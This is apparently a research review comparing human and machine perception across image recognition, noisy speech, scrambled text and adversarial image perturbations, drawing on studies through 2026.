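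The size of that advantage depends on what counts as a picture. A network called BiT-M was trained on 14 million different photographs, and on one of the study's estimates it was about as data-efficient as a child of six or seven. The comparison also slightly favours people. To avoid frustrating the children, the researchers used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which excluded pictures that models might recognise and people don't.

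Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons why children might learn from less data than networks. Children see objects move, touch them and choose where to look, while most networks learn from unconnected photographs. Humans may have evolved useful assumptions about how objects behave. Children might also get practice by imagining or dreaming about things they have seen. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and its youngest participants already had four years of experience.

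### Texture and shape

Early explanations of the gap focused on which visual features networks use. Researchers made pictures with conflicting clues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Most people call this a cat, while networks trained on ImageNet are much more likely to classify it as an elephant. Relying on texture could make a network worse at recognising distorted pictures, because noise and blur destroy texture long before they hide an outline.

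Shape bias measures this preference:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the share of answers that match a picture's shape rather than its texture when the two come from different objects. Answers that name neither object don't count. Huber and colleagues found a shape bias of between 88 and 97 per cent in every age group. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that transformers had a stronger shape bias than most conventional networks, though no model reached the human level.

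A preference for shape doesn't guarantee robustness. The networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the other models. More of this training strengthened the bias but made the networks worse at recognising randomly distorted pictures.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original finding. They argue that forcing a network to choose between two conflicting clues is a poor way to measure how much it depends on either, because a network that slightly prefers one clue may choose it every time yet manage well without it. They therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour and tested how well people and networks coped. Conventional networks depended mainly on local shape (small contours and parts), not on texture. Newer designs and training methods reduced this dependence considerably.

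The results also varied with the type of image. Models for everyday photographs relied most on shape and models for medical images on colour, while models for satellite and aerial images relied more heavily on texture. A label such as "texture-biased" therefore doesn't describe neural networks in general.

Texture bias has not disappeared either. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks trained on a small version of ImageNet still mostly classified images by texture when it conflicted with shape. Guiding their training with language shifted them towards shape.

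Silhouettes test more directly whether a model can use shape, because they contain no texture. In 2021, people recognised them better than models did. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, gave 80 silhouettes to 45 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Thirty-four of the models scored higher than the average of ten human observers, about 72 per cent. Some of the simpler models had an advantage because they had first learned the categories from other silhouettes. The commercial models answered from the picture and a list of 16 names. Their success shows that they can recognise an outline, though they might still follow texture when the two conflict.

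### Frontier models in 2026

Blur was another of the five tests on which people led in 2021. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) gave 14 newer models blurred photographs from the same benchmark, 160 at each of eight levels of blur. Chen divided each model's loss of accuracy by people's loss. If blur lowers people's accuracy by 50 points and a model's by 25, the result is 0.5. Chen counted a model as equal to people only if the result was reliably between 0.80 and 1.25.

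Seven of the 14 models met this standard, including Gemini-3.8-Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. So some frontier models matched people on this test, but none of the 14 tolerated more blur than people did.

The human figures come from only four observers, who saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds. The models had no such limit, and people might do better with more time. People and models performed equally on blur, but may not on other distortions. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on many corruptions, describes current models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile".

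Older models can still struggle with undistorted photographs. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) used 600 pictures of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The 25 participants chose the right category out of ten 92 per cent of the time when they saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, and 86 per cent of the time when they saw it for 50. At 200 milliseconds they clearly beat all the conventional networks and one of two transformers, but not CoCa, a 2022 model that learned from pictures and text together.

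## Does the comparison hold for noisy speech and scrambled text?

Speech recognisers have caught up with people much as image classifiers have. When Lippmann (1997) reviewed the evidence, machines often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clearly read speech, and the gap widened in noise. The best recognisers now transcribe a single English voice in noise at least as accurately as typical listeners. People still do better in echoing rooms, and results for overlapping voices are mixed. Language models can restore scrambled words, but most of the evidence on text comes from testing people and models separately.

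### Measuring noise and errors

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has one tenth.

The word error rate (WER), the measure used earlier for Whisper, counts the fewest changes that would correct a transcript:

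WER = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S, D and I are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words (substitutions, deletions and insertions) and N is the number of words spoken. Suppose someone says "please close the kitchen window" and a recogniser writes "please the chicken window now". It has missed "close", replaced "kitchen" and added "now", so its error rate is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Word accuracy is 100 per cent minus the error rate, and it falls below zero if the recogniser adds enough extra words.

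### Two tests with opposite results

Noever and McKee (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox*, conclude that machines fail badly at listening tasks that people find easy. Their 131 test clips included overlapping voices, speech in noise, reversed speech and audio CAPTCHAs, the garbled recordings that websites use to tell people from bots. The best of seven models, an audio version of GPT-4o, got nine clips right (6.9 per cent), while nine volunteers averaged 52 per cent. The paper also reports that people recognised 80 per cent of key words when the noise was as loud as the speech, and that a speech recogniser had error rates above 80 per cent in heavy noise.

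By contrast, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, found that modern recognisers beat people. They used recordings of English speech mixed with background noise at ratios from −2.5 to 10 dB. Twenty people transcribed recordings that lasted 11 seconds on average, and could pause and replay them. The table shows word accuracy:

| Listener | Clear speech | Noisy speech | Drop in points |
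|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| Whisper Base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 |

The choice of model clearly matters. QuartzNet, a small network, was nearly as accurate as people on clear speech but far less accurate than they were in noise, whereas Parakeet, which was trained on about 120,000 hours of English, lost hardly any accuracy in noise. But both studies tested Whisper Base. It got 85.4 per cent of the words right in one and 4.6 per cent of the clips right in the other, so the choice of model can't be the main reason the studies disagree.

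Some of the gap probably comes from scoring. Noever and McKee appear to count a clip as correct only if the whole transcript is right. If its errors were independent, a recogniser that gets 85 per cent of words right would get only about 20 per cent of ten-word sentences entirely right (0.85¹⁰).

The recordings probably matter more. CAPTCHA designers try to make recordings that defeat recognisers, and a clip of two people talking contains two different sentences that a recogniser could transcribe. When Noever and McKee used another program to separate the voices before transcription, the recogniser became much more accurate on those clips.

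The paper's human figures also need caution. It calls people "near-perfect", although they averaged 52 per cent. The volunteers apparently heard only 23 of the 131 clips, and the paper drew partly on earlier studies for speech in noise, so the 80 per cent may not be its own measurement. Two of the seven models got nothing right, and they may never have worked properly, since the paper lists 262 runs with errors, exactly twice the number of clips.

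The newer study did not test very heavy noise. Its noisiest recordings had less than twice as much noise power as speech power. Its averages also treat any accuracy below zero as zero. In a larger test on recordings processed by noise-removal software, Whisper sometimes repeated itself so much that its accuracy fell as low as −2,061 per cent. Including a single score like that would distort the average, but treating it as zero hides how bad the transcript would be for someone relying on it.

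Noise-removal software made speech harder to recognise for people and for the large recognisers. People's accuracy fell from 85.6 per cent on the noisy recordings to 81.2 per cent or less on the processed ones. QuartzNet's accuracy, by contrast, rose from 58.2 per cent to as much as 72.7 per cent. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the large recognisers had trained on plenty of noisy speech but not on the odd distortions the software introduces.

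### Other languages, rooms and listeners

Native speakers don't necessarily recognize noisy speech better than machines do. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) tested British listeners in pub noise and in static noise shaped like speech. Whisper large-v3 matched the listeners in pub noise and beat them in every other condition, according to the University of Zurich news article *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. That version of Whisper was trained on more than 500 years of speech, while people reach the same level within a few years of life.

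Performance in English doesn't carry over fully to other languages or acoustic settings. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) measured the signal-to-noise ratio at which a listener recognises half the words. By this measure, the largest Whisper model resembled a person with mild hearing loss on unpredictable American English sentences, and its result was 4.9 dB worse in German. In echoing rooms, it trailed human listeners by at least 5.9 dB, which means the noise had to be about a quarter as powerful for it to recognise half the words.

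People also differ greatly from one another. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, played 40 Arabic sentences in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft to 20 sighted people with normal hearing, ten blind people and ten people with hearing loss. Two recognisers, Whisper and TurboScribe, transcribed the same recordings:

| Listener | +10 dB | +5 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
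|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 98% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Sighted people | 95% | 88% | 75% | 60% |
| Whisper | 94% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| TurboScribe | 92% | 82% | 65% | 50% |
| People with hearing loss | 80% | 65% | 45% | 25% |

The recognisers' decline in heavy noise was much closer to that of sighted people than to that of people with hearing loss, the group Aldholmi compares them to. From the easiest to the hardest condition, Whisper lost 39 points, sighted people 35 and people with hearing loss 55. Overall, the recognisers did not differ significantly from sighted people. The people with hearing loss also took the test without their hearing aids, and everyone could replay each sentence as often as they liked, which is rarely possible in conversation.

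People and machines can both fail to understand a very unusual voice. Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker*, worked with a Czech teenager whose spinal injury had severely impaired their speech. Whisper large-v3 did not recognise a single word. Eight people who didn't know the teenager had a character error rate of 118 per cent, meaning they made more errors than there were letters to transcribe.

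Practice helped both people and models. The teenager's assistants had an average error rate of 71 per cent on the same short recordings, and training a small version of Whisper on more than 27 hours of the teenager's speech brought its error rate down to 57 per cent. The best assistant did better, at 42 per cent, but had helped to prepare the data and so knew what sort of sentences to expect.

### Several people talking at once

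Overlapping voices are harder because the interference is also speech. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses 96 English scenes in which a background voice mentions a fact that the listener will need later. That voice ranged from 8 dB above the foreground speech to 8 dB below it. At the loudest setting, three paid listeners caught the fact 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of three models. The human lead disappeared at the quietest setting, where both caught it about 16 per cent of the time. The human figures are rough, though, because there were only three listeners and the voices were synthetic.

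In a test of longer recordings, one model did better than people. Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, mixed two stories of about three minutes each, one read by a man and one by a woman, at equal loudness. They asked 40 listeners to follow one voice, then gave them multiple-choice questions about both stories. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The listeners were native speakers of Hindi or Kannada, with English as a second language:

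| Language | People, chosen voice | People, other voice | Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen voice | Gemini 2.5 Pro, other voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 91.0% | 59.0% | 97.0% | 82.5% |
| Kannada | 80.8% | 45.0% | 88.5% | 82.0% |
| English | 72.5% | 60.4% | 87.8% | 82.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most questions about the voice it had been told to ignore, whereas people missed much of what that voice said. In Hindi and Kannada, the other models did worse than people on the voice they had been told to follow. GPT-4o, for example, scored 83.5 per cent in Hindi and 73.0 per cent in Kannada.

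Some of Gemini's advantage may come from memory, because people had to remember three minutes of speech before they saw the questions. Each question also offered four possible answers, and the story provided plenty of context. In Xiong and colleagues' scenes, the model had to produce one brief detail by itself, which may be why a newer Gemini model did worse there.

### Leaving words out or making them up

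When people can't make out a word, they often omit it. In Aldholmi's error breakdown, missing words made up about half of the sighted listeners' errors but only about a sixth of Whisper's. Whisper's errors were mostly wrong or extra words. The breakdown doesn't add up to the overall error rates, so only the broad pattern is worth relying on. Patman and Chodroff found something similar in English. Their listeners tended to write down grammatical fragments, while Whisper was more likely to complete the sentence with wrong information.

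An older experiment shows the same contrast with single sounds. In *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison with Human Perception Results*, Kong, Choi and Shattuck-Hufnagel (2016) asked 20 adults to identify consonants in white noise and to answer even if unsure. The adults still gave no answer at −20 dB, where the noise had a hundred times the power of the speech. Two speech recognisers of the time mostly output "s", a hissing sound similar to the noise.

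A model can therefore match human accuracy and still behave differently. In *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise*, Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its transcripts differed substantially from theirs, especially in heavy noise.

Current voice assistants can respond that they didn't hear, but how often they do so varies. In the experiment with background voices, GPT Realtime 2.1 gave this response for 42 to 56 per cent of its misses at every noise level. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it for 44.4 per cent of its misses when the voice was loudest but 6.2 per cent when it was quietest, so the rate fell as misses became more common. Across the three models, the share of answers that instead gave a fact from the louder foreground speech rose from 6.9 to 18.4 per cent.

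### Scrambled letters

A popular internet message claims that Cambridge researchers found jumbled words easy to read as long as the first and last letters stay in place. No such study took place at Cambridge, according to Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, who ran a real one at Durham. They tracked the eyes of 30 students reading 80 sentences with letters swapped in the longer content words, about 40 per cent of all words:

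| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, but half said they hadn't understood a few words. Still, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge notes that people often don't notice such misspellings.

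Swapping letters slows reading much less than replacing them does. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading took three times as long when words had wrong letters in the middle, as in "prkylem", and four times as long when the wrong letters came first, as in "fyoblem". Readers could not have been relying on context alone, because the context was the same whether the letters were swapped or replaced.

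A scrambled word still contains all its letters, which usually identify it. The five inner letters of "problem" can appear in 120 different orders, but only one makes an English word. "Form" and "from" are an exception because they differ only in the order of their inner letters. Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, proposes that such pairs are rare in English and that the surrounding words usually settle which one is meant. To test how much letter order matters to a model, Sperduti trained versions of BERT, an older language model, on either normal or scrambled Wikipedia text. Scrambling reduced performance less than expected.

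Larger models can also repair scrambled words. *Word Form Matters* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which GPT-4 and other advanced models accurately reconstructed words after extreme scrambling, a harsher test than swapping a few letters. But that study measured whether models could recover the text, while Rayner and colleagues measured how fast people read, so the results don't show whether models or people cope better.

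### What tokens have to do with it

People see letters, but most language models receive each token as a number. "Problem" is usually one token, whereas "probelm" might become three: "pro", "bel" and "m". The two spellings look almost the same to people, but the model receives different numbers for them. To recognise the misspelled word, the model must have learned how the pieces relate to the usual spelling, probably partly from the many typing errors in its training text.

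Reordering whole words, by contrast, leaves nearly all the tokens intact. A model that relies mostly on which words are present could therefore give the same answer to a sentence and to a meaningless shuffle of it.

### Shuffled sentences

Researchers have tested models on scrambled text using natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, found that models often gave the same answer after the words had been shuffled, although people struggle to understand such sentences. For 98.7 per cent of the examples in one large collection, at least one shuffled version received the right label. Random guessing would produce nearly the same figure, because a model that guessed among the three labels would be right at least once in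 ten shuffles 98 per cent of the time.

*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta et al., 2021) provides stronger evidence. The models it tested gave confident answers to incoherent text, and models trained on shuffled sentences did nearly as well as the best models of the time. The tests must therefore have depended little on word order. If one sentence mentions a man and a guitar and the other a man and music, a model can often guess how the sentences are related from those words alone, much as vision-language models can answer some questions without the picture. Training the models to recognise invalid sentences reduced the problem without lowering their scores on normal ones.

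Keeping the same answer after the words are shuffled is sometimes reasonable. "Guitar a playing is man a" has only one likely meaning, which a careful reader could work out. But the words in "the dog bit the man" can also form "the man bit the dog", so a shuffled version no longer shows who bit whom, and the right response is to say so. The models in these two studies normally had to choose a label. Chatbots can point out that a sentence makes no sense, but results from 2021 classifiers don't show how often current chatbots do.

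## Can small deliberate changes to an image mislead people as well as models?

Changes too slight to alter what a photograph shows can change a neural network's answer, but they shift people's choices by only a few percentage points. Larger changes can make most people name a different object if the attacker computes them with a network trained to resist attacks. However, changes that large may actually add parts of the new object to the picture.

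### How attackers compute a perturbation

An attacker who has a network's weights can use the same gradient method that produced some of the fooling images, but starting from a real photograph. The gradient, written ∇, measures how each colour value affects the probability of the target class. Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α × sign(∇ log p(target | xₖ)))

The sign function reduces each number in the gradient to +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same amount, α. The clip function pulls back any value that has moved further from the original than the budget allows. An attacker who wants a mistake of any kind lowers the probability of the right class instead.

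Tiny changes to an image can add up to change a model's answer because an image has so many values to change. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that changing one value by one brightness level, out of 255, moves the gap between the scores for "cat" and "dog" by only 0.00001. If every value changes by two levels in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the gap typically moves by about 0.008. Choosing each direction to favour "dog" moves the gap by about 3 points, enough to overturn a 2-point lead for "cat". Real networks respond less simply than this, which is why attackers recalculate the gradient at each step.

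A perturbation made for one network often fools others, including those with a different design or training data. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker target a system whose weights are secret. Transfer works better when the attacker computes the perturbation against several networks at once, since a change that fools five networks is more likely to exploit something a sixth also relies on. Experiments on people also depend on transfer, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's brain.

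### Pictures shown for about 70 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed perturbations against ten networks at once. They put a filter in front of each network to imitate how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. The pictures came from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each perturbation pushed a picture towards the other category in its pair.

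The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of masks, and pressed one of two buttons. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 levels, which was enough to be visible on the screen. People with unlimited time could generally still tell what the picture showed.

Any visible pattern might cause mistakes by making a picture harder to see. To control for this, the team also added each perturbation upside down, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the object. On two networks that had not been used to make the pictures, the unflipped perturbations succeeded 57 to 89 per cent of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of answers.

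People also made more mistakes with the unflipped perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, analysed the same data and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The evidence was weakest for spiders and snakes.

In another condition, neither of the two possible answers was correct. People might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog", and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of categories, more than half of their answers matched the category that the perturbation favoured. A perturbation that only hid parts of the aeroplane would have given them no reason to prefer "dog".

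Hiding detail may still explain some of the extra mistakes. In a follow-up with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate for cats and dogs was 13.5 per cent with the perturbation and 8.9 per cent with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the larger perturbations may have covered features that people needed.

### Unhurried choices between two versions

To test smaller changes, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a cat, for example, rather than asking them to name the object. The pictures stayed on the screen until the person chose. Because both versions showed the same object, the object itself gave no reason to pick one over the other, so even a weak influence from the perturbation could be detected.

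The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255. The shifts below are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets, measured from the 50 per cent expected by chance:

| Experiment | People | First version | Second version | Shift towards the networks' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | Perturbed towards the object's own class | Perturbed away from that class | 3 to 5 points |
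| 3 | 396 | Perturbed towards a different class | Same perturbation, mirrored left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | 389 | Perturbed towards one wrong class | Perturbed towards another wrong class | 5 to 7 points |

Each experiment covers a weakness in another. In Experiment 2, the perturbation might simply have sharpened one picture of a cat and blurred the other. Experiment 3 avoided this by using the same pattern in both pictures, mirrored in one, but the unmirrored version looked more distorted, and people might have chosen it for that. In Experiment 4, people judged the same pair on two different questions, such as which picture was more like a dog and which was more like a bottle. Their choices changed with the question, so they can't have been picking the more distorted picture every time.

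People still saw the original object in the altered images and made few mistakes when asked to identify single pictures, even at a perturbation budget of 16. Someone comparing two altered omelettes did not mistake either for a cat, so being asked which looked more like a cat must have seemed rather odd.

The effect was also far weaker in people than in networks. At a budget of 2 in Experiment 4, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52 per cent of the time. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations did so 85.3 per cent of the time. Measured from 50 per cent, the network's shift was about 18 times as large. A shift of 2 points would be too small to detect in one person's answers, but it was detectable here because nearly 400 people each made 96 choices.

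A picture's effect on a separate network was also only a weak predictor of its effect on people, with a correlation between 0.13 and 0.29. In a fifth experiment, perturbations made with transformers influenced people more than those made with conventional networks. The transformers' perturbations tended to follow the edges of objects, which may explain the difference, although edge strength was only weakly related to people's choices (a correlation of 0.16).

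### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

The standard defence against these attacks is adversarial training, which means attacking a network while it learns. For each training picture x with label y, the designers search for the perturbation δ that does most harm, then adjust the network's weights θ to reduce that harm:

minimise over θ: average of [max L(f(x + δ; θ), y)], with δ inside the budget

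L is the loss, as in the attacks on single channels. The search has to start again whenever the weights change. The usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

An adversarially trained network can still be fooled, but it takes larger perturbations, which often look less like noise and more like parts of the target object. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether these perturbations also fool people. They used an ordinary ResNet50 network and three versions of it trained against attacks of different strengths. Participants recruited online saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask, and chose among nine animal categories.

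At an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from the best of the adversarially trained networks changed about 90 per cent of people's answers. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 11 per cent by chance. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, did not work either.

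The starting picture mattered little. People chose the target category 55 per cent of the time when the team started from assorted internet photographs, and 70 per cent when it started from random noise. The noise result is less impressive than it sounds, because noise contains no animal to compete with the target and people had to pick one of the nine categories. The researchers note that the pictures made from noise were often unconvincing for some categories.

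### Is an L2 budget of 30 small?

Gaziv and colleagues scaled colour values to run from 0 to 1. If a perturbation with an L2 size of 30 is spread evenly over 150,528 values, each one changes by

30 / √150,528 = 30 / 388 ≈ 0.077

That is 20 levels out of 255, or about 8 per cent of the full range. The team calls this low because two unrelated ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130, and because random changes of this size don't stop people recognising objects.

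However, the changes allowed by an L2 budget can be concentrated in one part of an image. Changing one pixel from black to white alters three colour values by 1 each, so a budget of 30 allows 300 such changes (30² = 900 = 3 × 300), enough for a solid square about 17 pixels wide. At half the contrast, the square could be about 35 pixels wide, large enough for a crude drawing of an animal's face. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that, with a budget above 20, anyone can fool people by pasting in the target object, without a network to guide the changes.

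The budgets in the human experiments are easier to compare as changes per colour value:

| Study | Largest typical change, out of 255 | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran and colleagues, Experiments 2–4 | 2 to 16 | Choices between two versions shifted by 3 to 7 points |
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32 | 4 to 9 points more mistakes |
| Gaziv and colleagues, ordinary network | 20 | Almost none |
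| Gaziv and colleagues, adversarially trained network | 20 | About 90% of answers changed |

The difference came from the network that produced the perturbations. Their size doesn't explain it, because the 2018 experiment allowed larger changes and had a much smaller effect. But a change of 20 levels is not especially small, since it is five times the limit in the usual robustness test for ImageNet.

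It is also doubtful that the pictures misled people. If an attacker repaints a dog until it has a bird's beak and feathers, someone who answers "bird" is describing what is there. Elsayed and colleagues could argue that their participants had made mistakes, because people with more time usually gave the original answer. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the effect was much the same whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds, as one would expect if the new features were plainly visible. A few seconds of viewing might have changed some answers, but the study didn't test this.

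### Attacks on a monkey's neurons

Smaller perturbations can have large effects on single neurons. Guo and colleagues recorded from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where neurons respond to complex features such as those of faces and animals. They could not calculate the neurons' gradients, so they approximated the neurons with a network. Over six days, they showed the monkey normal and perturbed pictures, trained the network to predict the responses, and used it to design the next day's perturbations.

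At each of 21 recording sites, they measured how much a perturbation of a given size could change the response. They divided this by how much the response normally varied from picture to picture, so that they could compare the monkey's neurons with units in artificial networks. Units in an ordinary ResNet50 were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive.

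The neurons are probably more sensitive than measured, since a better copy would allow stronger attacks. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of the smallest perturbations grew 2.7 times as the copy improved. Those perturbations had an L2 size of 1, which is less than one level per colour value. People could hardly detect them when asked whether two pictures were identical, answering correctly 51 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50.

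Perturbations with an average L2 size of 4 could make a neuron respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred category as to one from its most preferred category. At an average size of 10, the response averaged 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the most preferred category. The perturbed pictures usually looked nothing like that category.

If single neurons are so easy to disturb, it is puzzling that recognition is so stable. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct the errors by combining signals from many neurons, or that recognition is less stable than people think. Each of their attacks targeted one recording site. Changing what the monkey perceived might require altering the activity of thousands of neurons together, which is much harder. The results also come from a single animal.

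*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) later looked for the same pattern in models of the human brain. It used brain scans of people looking at photographs and focused on areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Models built on adversarially trained networks showed brain-like responses to targeted perturbations, but models built on standard networks did not. How real brain areas would respond to the perturbed pictures is still unknown.

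### How robust are the best models?

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed the 186 models on RobustBench, a public ranking that attacks every model in the same way. The table shows the most robust model in each category, along with the accuracy of the best ordinary model on unaltered pictures:

| Pictures | Budget | Robust model, no attack | Robust model, under attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
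|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Some of the accuracy gap on unaltered pictures arises because the robust models use older or smaller designs. When Bunzel compared ImageNet models of the same design, adversarial training still lowered accuracy on these pictures by an average of 8.5 percentage points. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024, so better results than those in the table may now be possible.

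Larger networks and more training data improve accuracy under attack, but only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10 and used the results to predict that this accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent, however large the network. Matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

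The team estimated human accuracy from the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had misclassified. Three team members classified about 64 per cent of these correctly. Assuming that people would get all the other pictures right, human accuracy would be about 90 per cent. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In some of these, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, and most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network. No model should be expected to score 100 per cent on a test that includes such pictures.

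The human figure is an estimate from three raters who knew the project. It isn't directly comparable with the network's figure because the attack used the network's own gradients and was not designed to fool people. The researchers say the figure doesn't show how people would perform on images designed to fool them.

Large commercial models remain vulnerable too. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberately altered images misled ten leading models that accept images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6, in 77.1 per cent of attempts on average. The attackers had no access to the models' weights. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models, and the study does not show how well those versions resist the attack.

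### Does robustness make a model see as people do?

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks work on people, which might suggest that these networks divide the world into categories much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, with pictures designed to make two robust networks disagree. They used a program that generates realistic pictures, rather than altering photographs, and searched its output for images that one network would call, say, a lion and the other a garbage truck.

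Sixty people chose between the two labels for these pictures, with no time limit. Each person's answer matched the majority of the other participants about 86 per cent of the time, so the pictures were not too ambiguous for people to label consistently. The four networks matched people's answers between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures designed around them.

That result shows only that none of the four networks was noticeably closer to people than the rest. The two networks being compared always gave opposite answers, so every human answer matched exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks had to be 50 per cent. One network could still have scored well above 50 per cent at the expense of the others.

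The stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. Their answers matched those of individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. More robust networks did not reliably give answers closer to people's. Adversarial training only controls how a network responds to pictures very close to its training pictures, and these generated pictures were further away.

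Researchers have also used networks to look for images that different people read differently. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025), 246 people labelled nearly 20,000 artificial digits that lay close to the point where a network's classification changes. These digits were new images, so like the generated lions and trucks they reveal little about small changes to an existing photograph.

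### Three explanations

One explanation is that networks learn from patterns that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these patterns predict the label without being part of what makes something a cat or a dog. A perturbation could then change the patterns without visibly changing the animal. This would explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn similar patterns. It also fits the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures after adversarial training, since the network would be giving up useful but fragile patterns.

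The explanation needs some adjustment for people, because perturbations from ordinary networks would not have shifted their choices if they ignored these features completely. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in pictures, though networks depend on them far more. The results with adversarially trained networks support this account, since a network that can no longer rely on fragile patterns has to use features that people also use.

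A second explanation is geometric. Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it sometimes makes mistakes on noisy pictures with very many pixels. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and random noise with a standard deviation of σ per colour value causes mistakes at a rate p. The distance from the original picture to the boundary is then

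distance = −σ × z(p)

where z is the function used earlier for false alarms. If σ is 0.1 and the noise causes mistakes 1 per cent of the time, the distance is 0.23. The noise itself has an L2 size of about 39, because nearly all of it points in directions that don't lead to the boundary. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary could be less than a hundredth as large.

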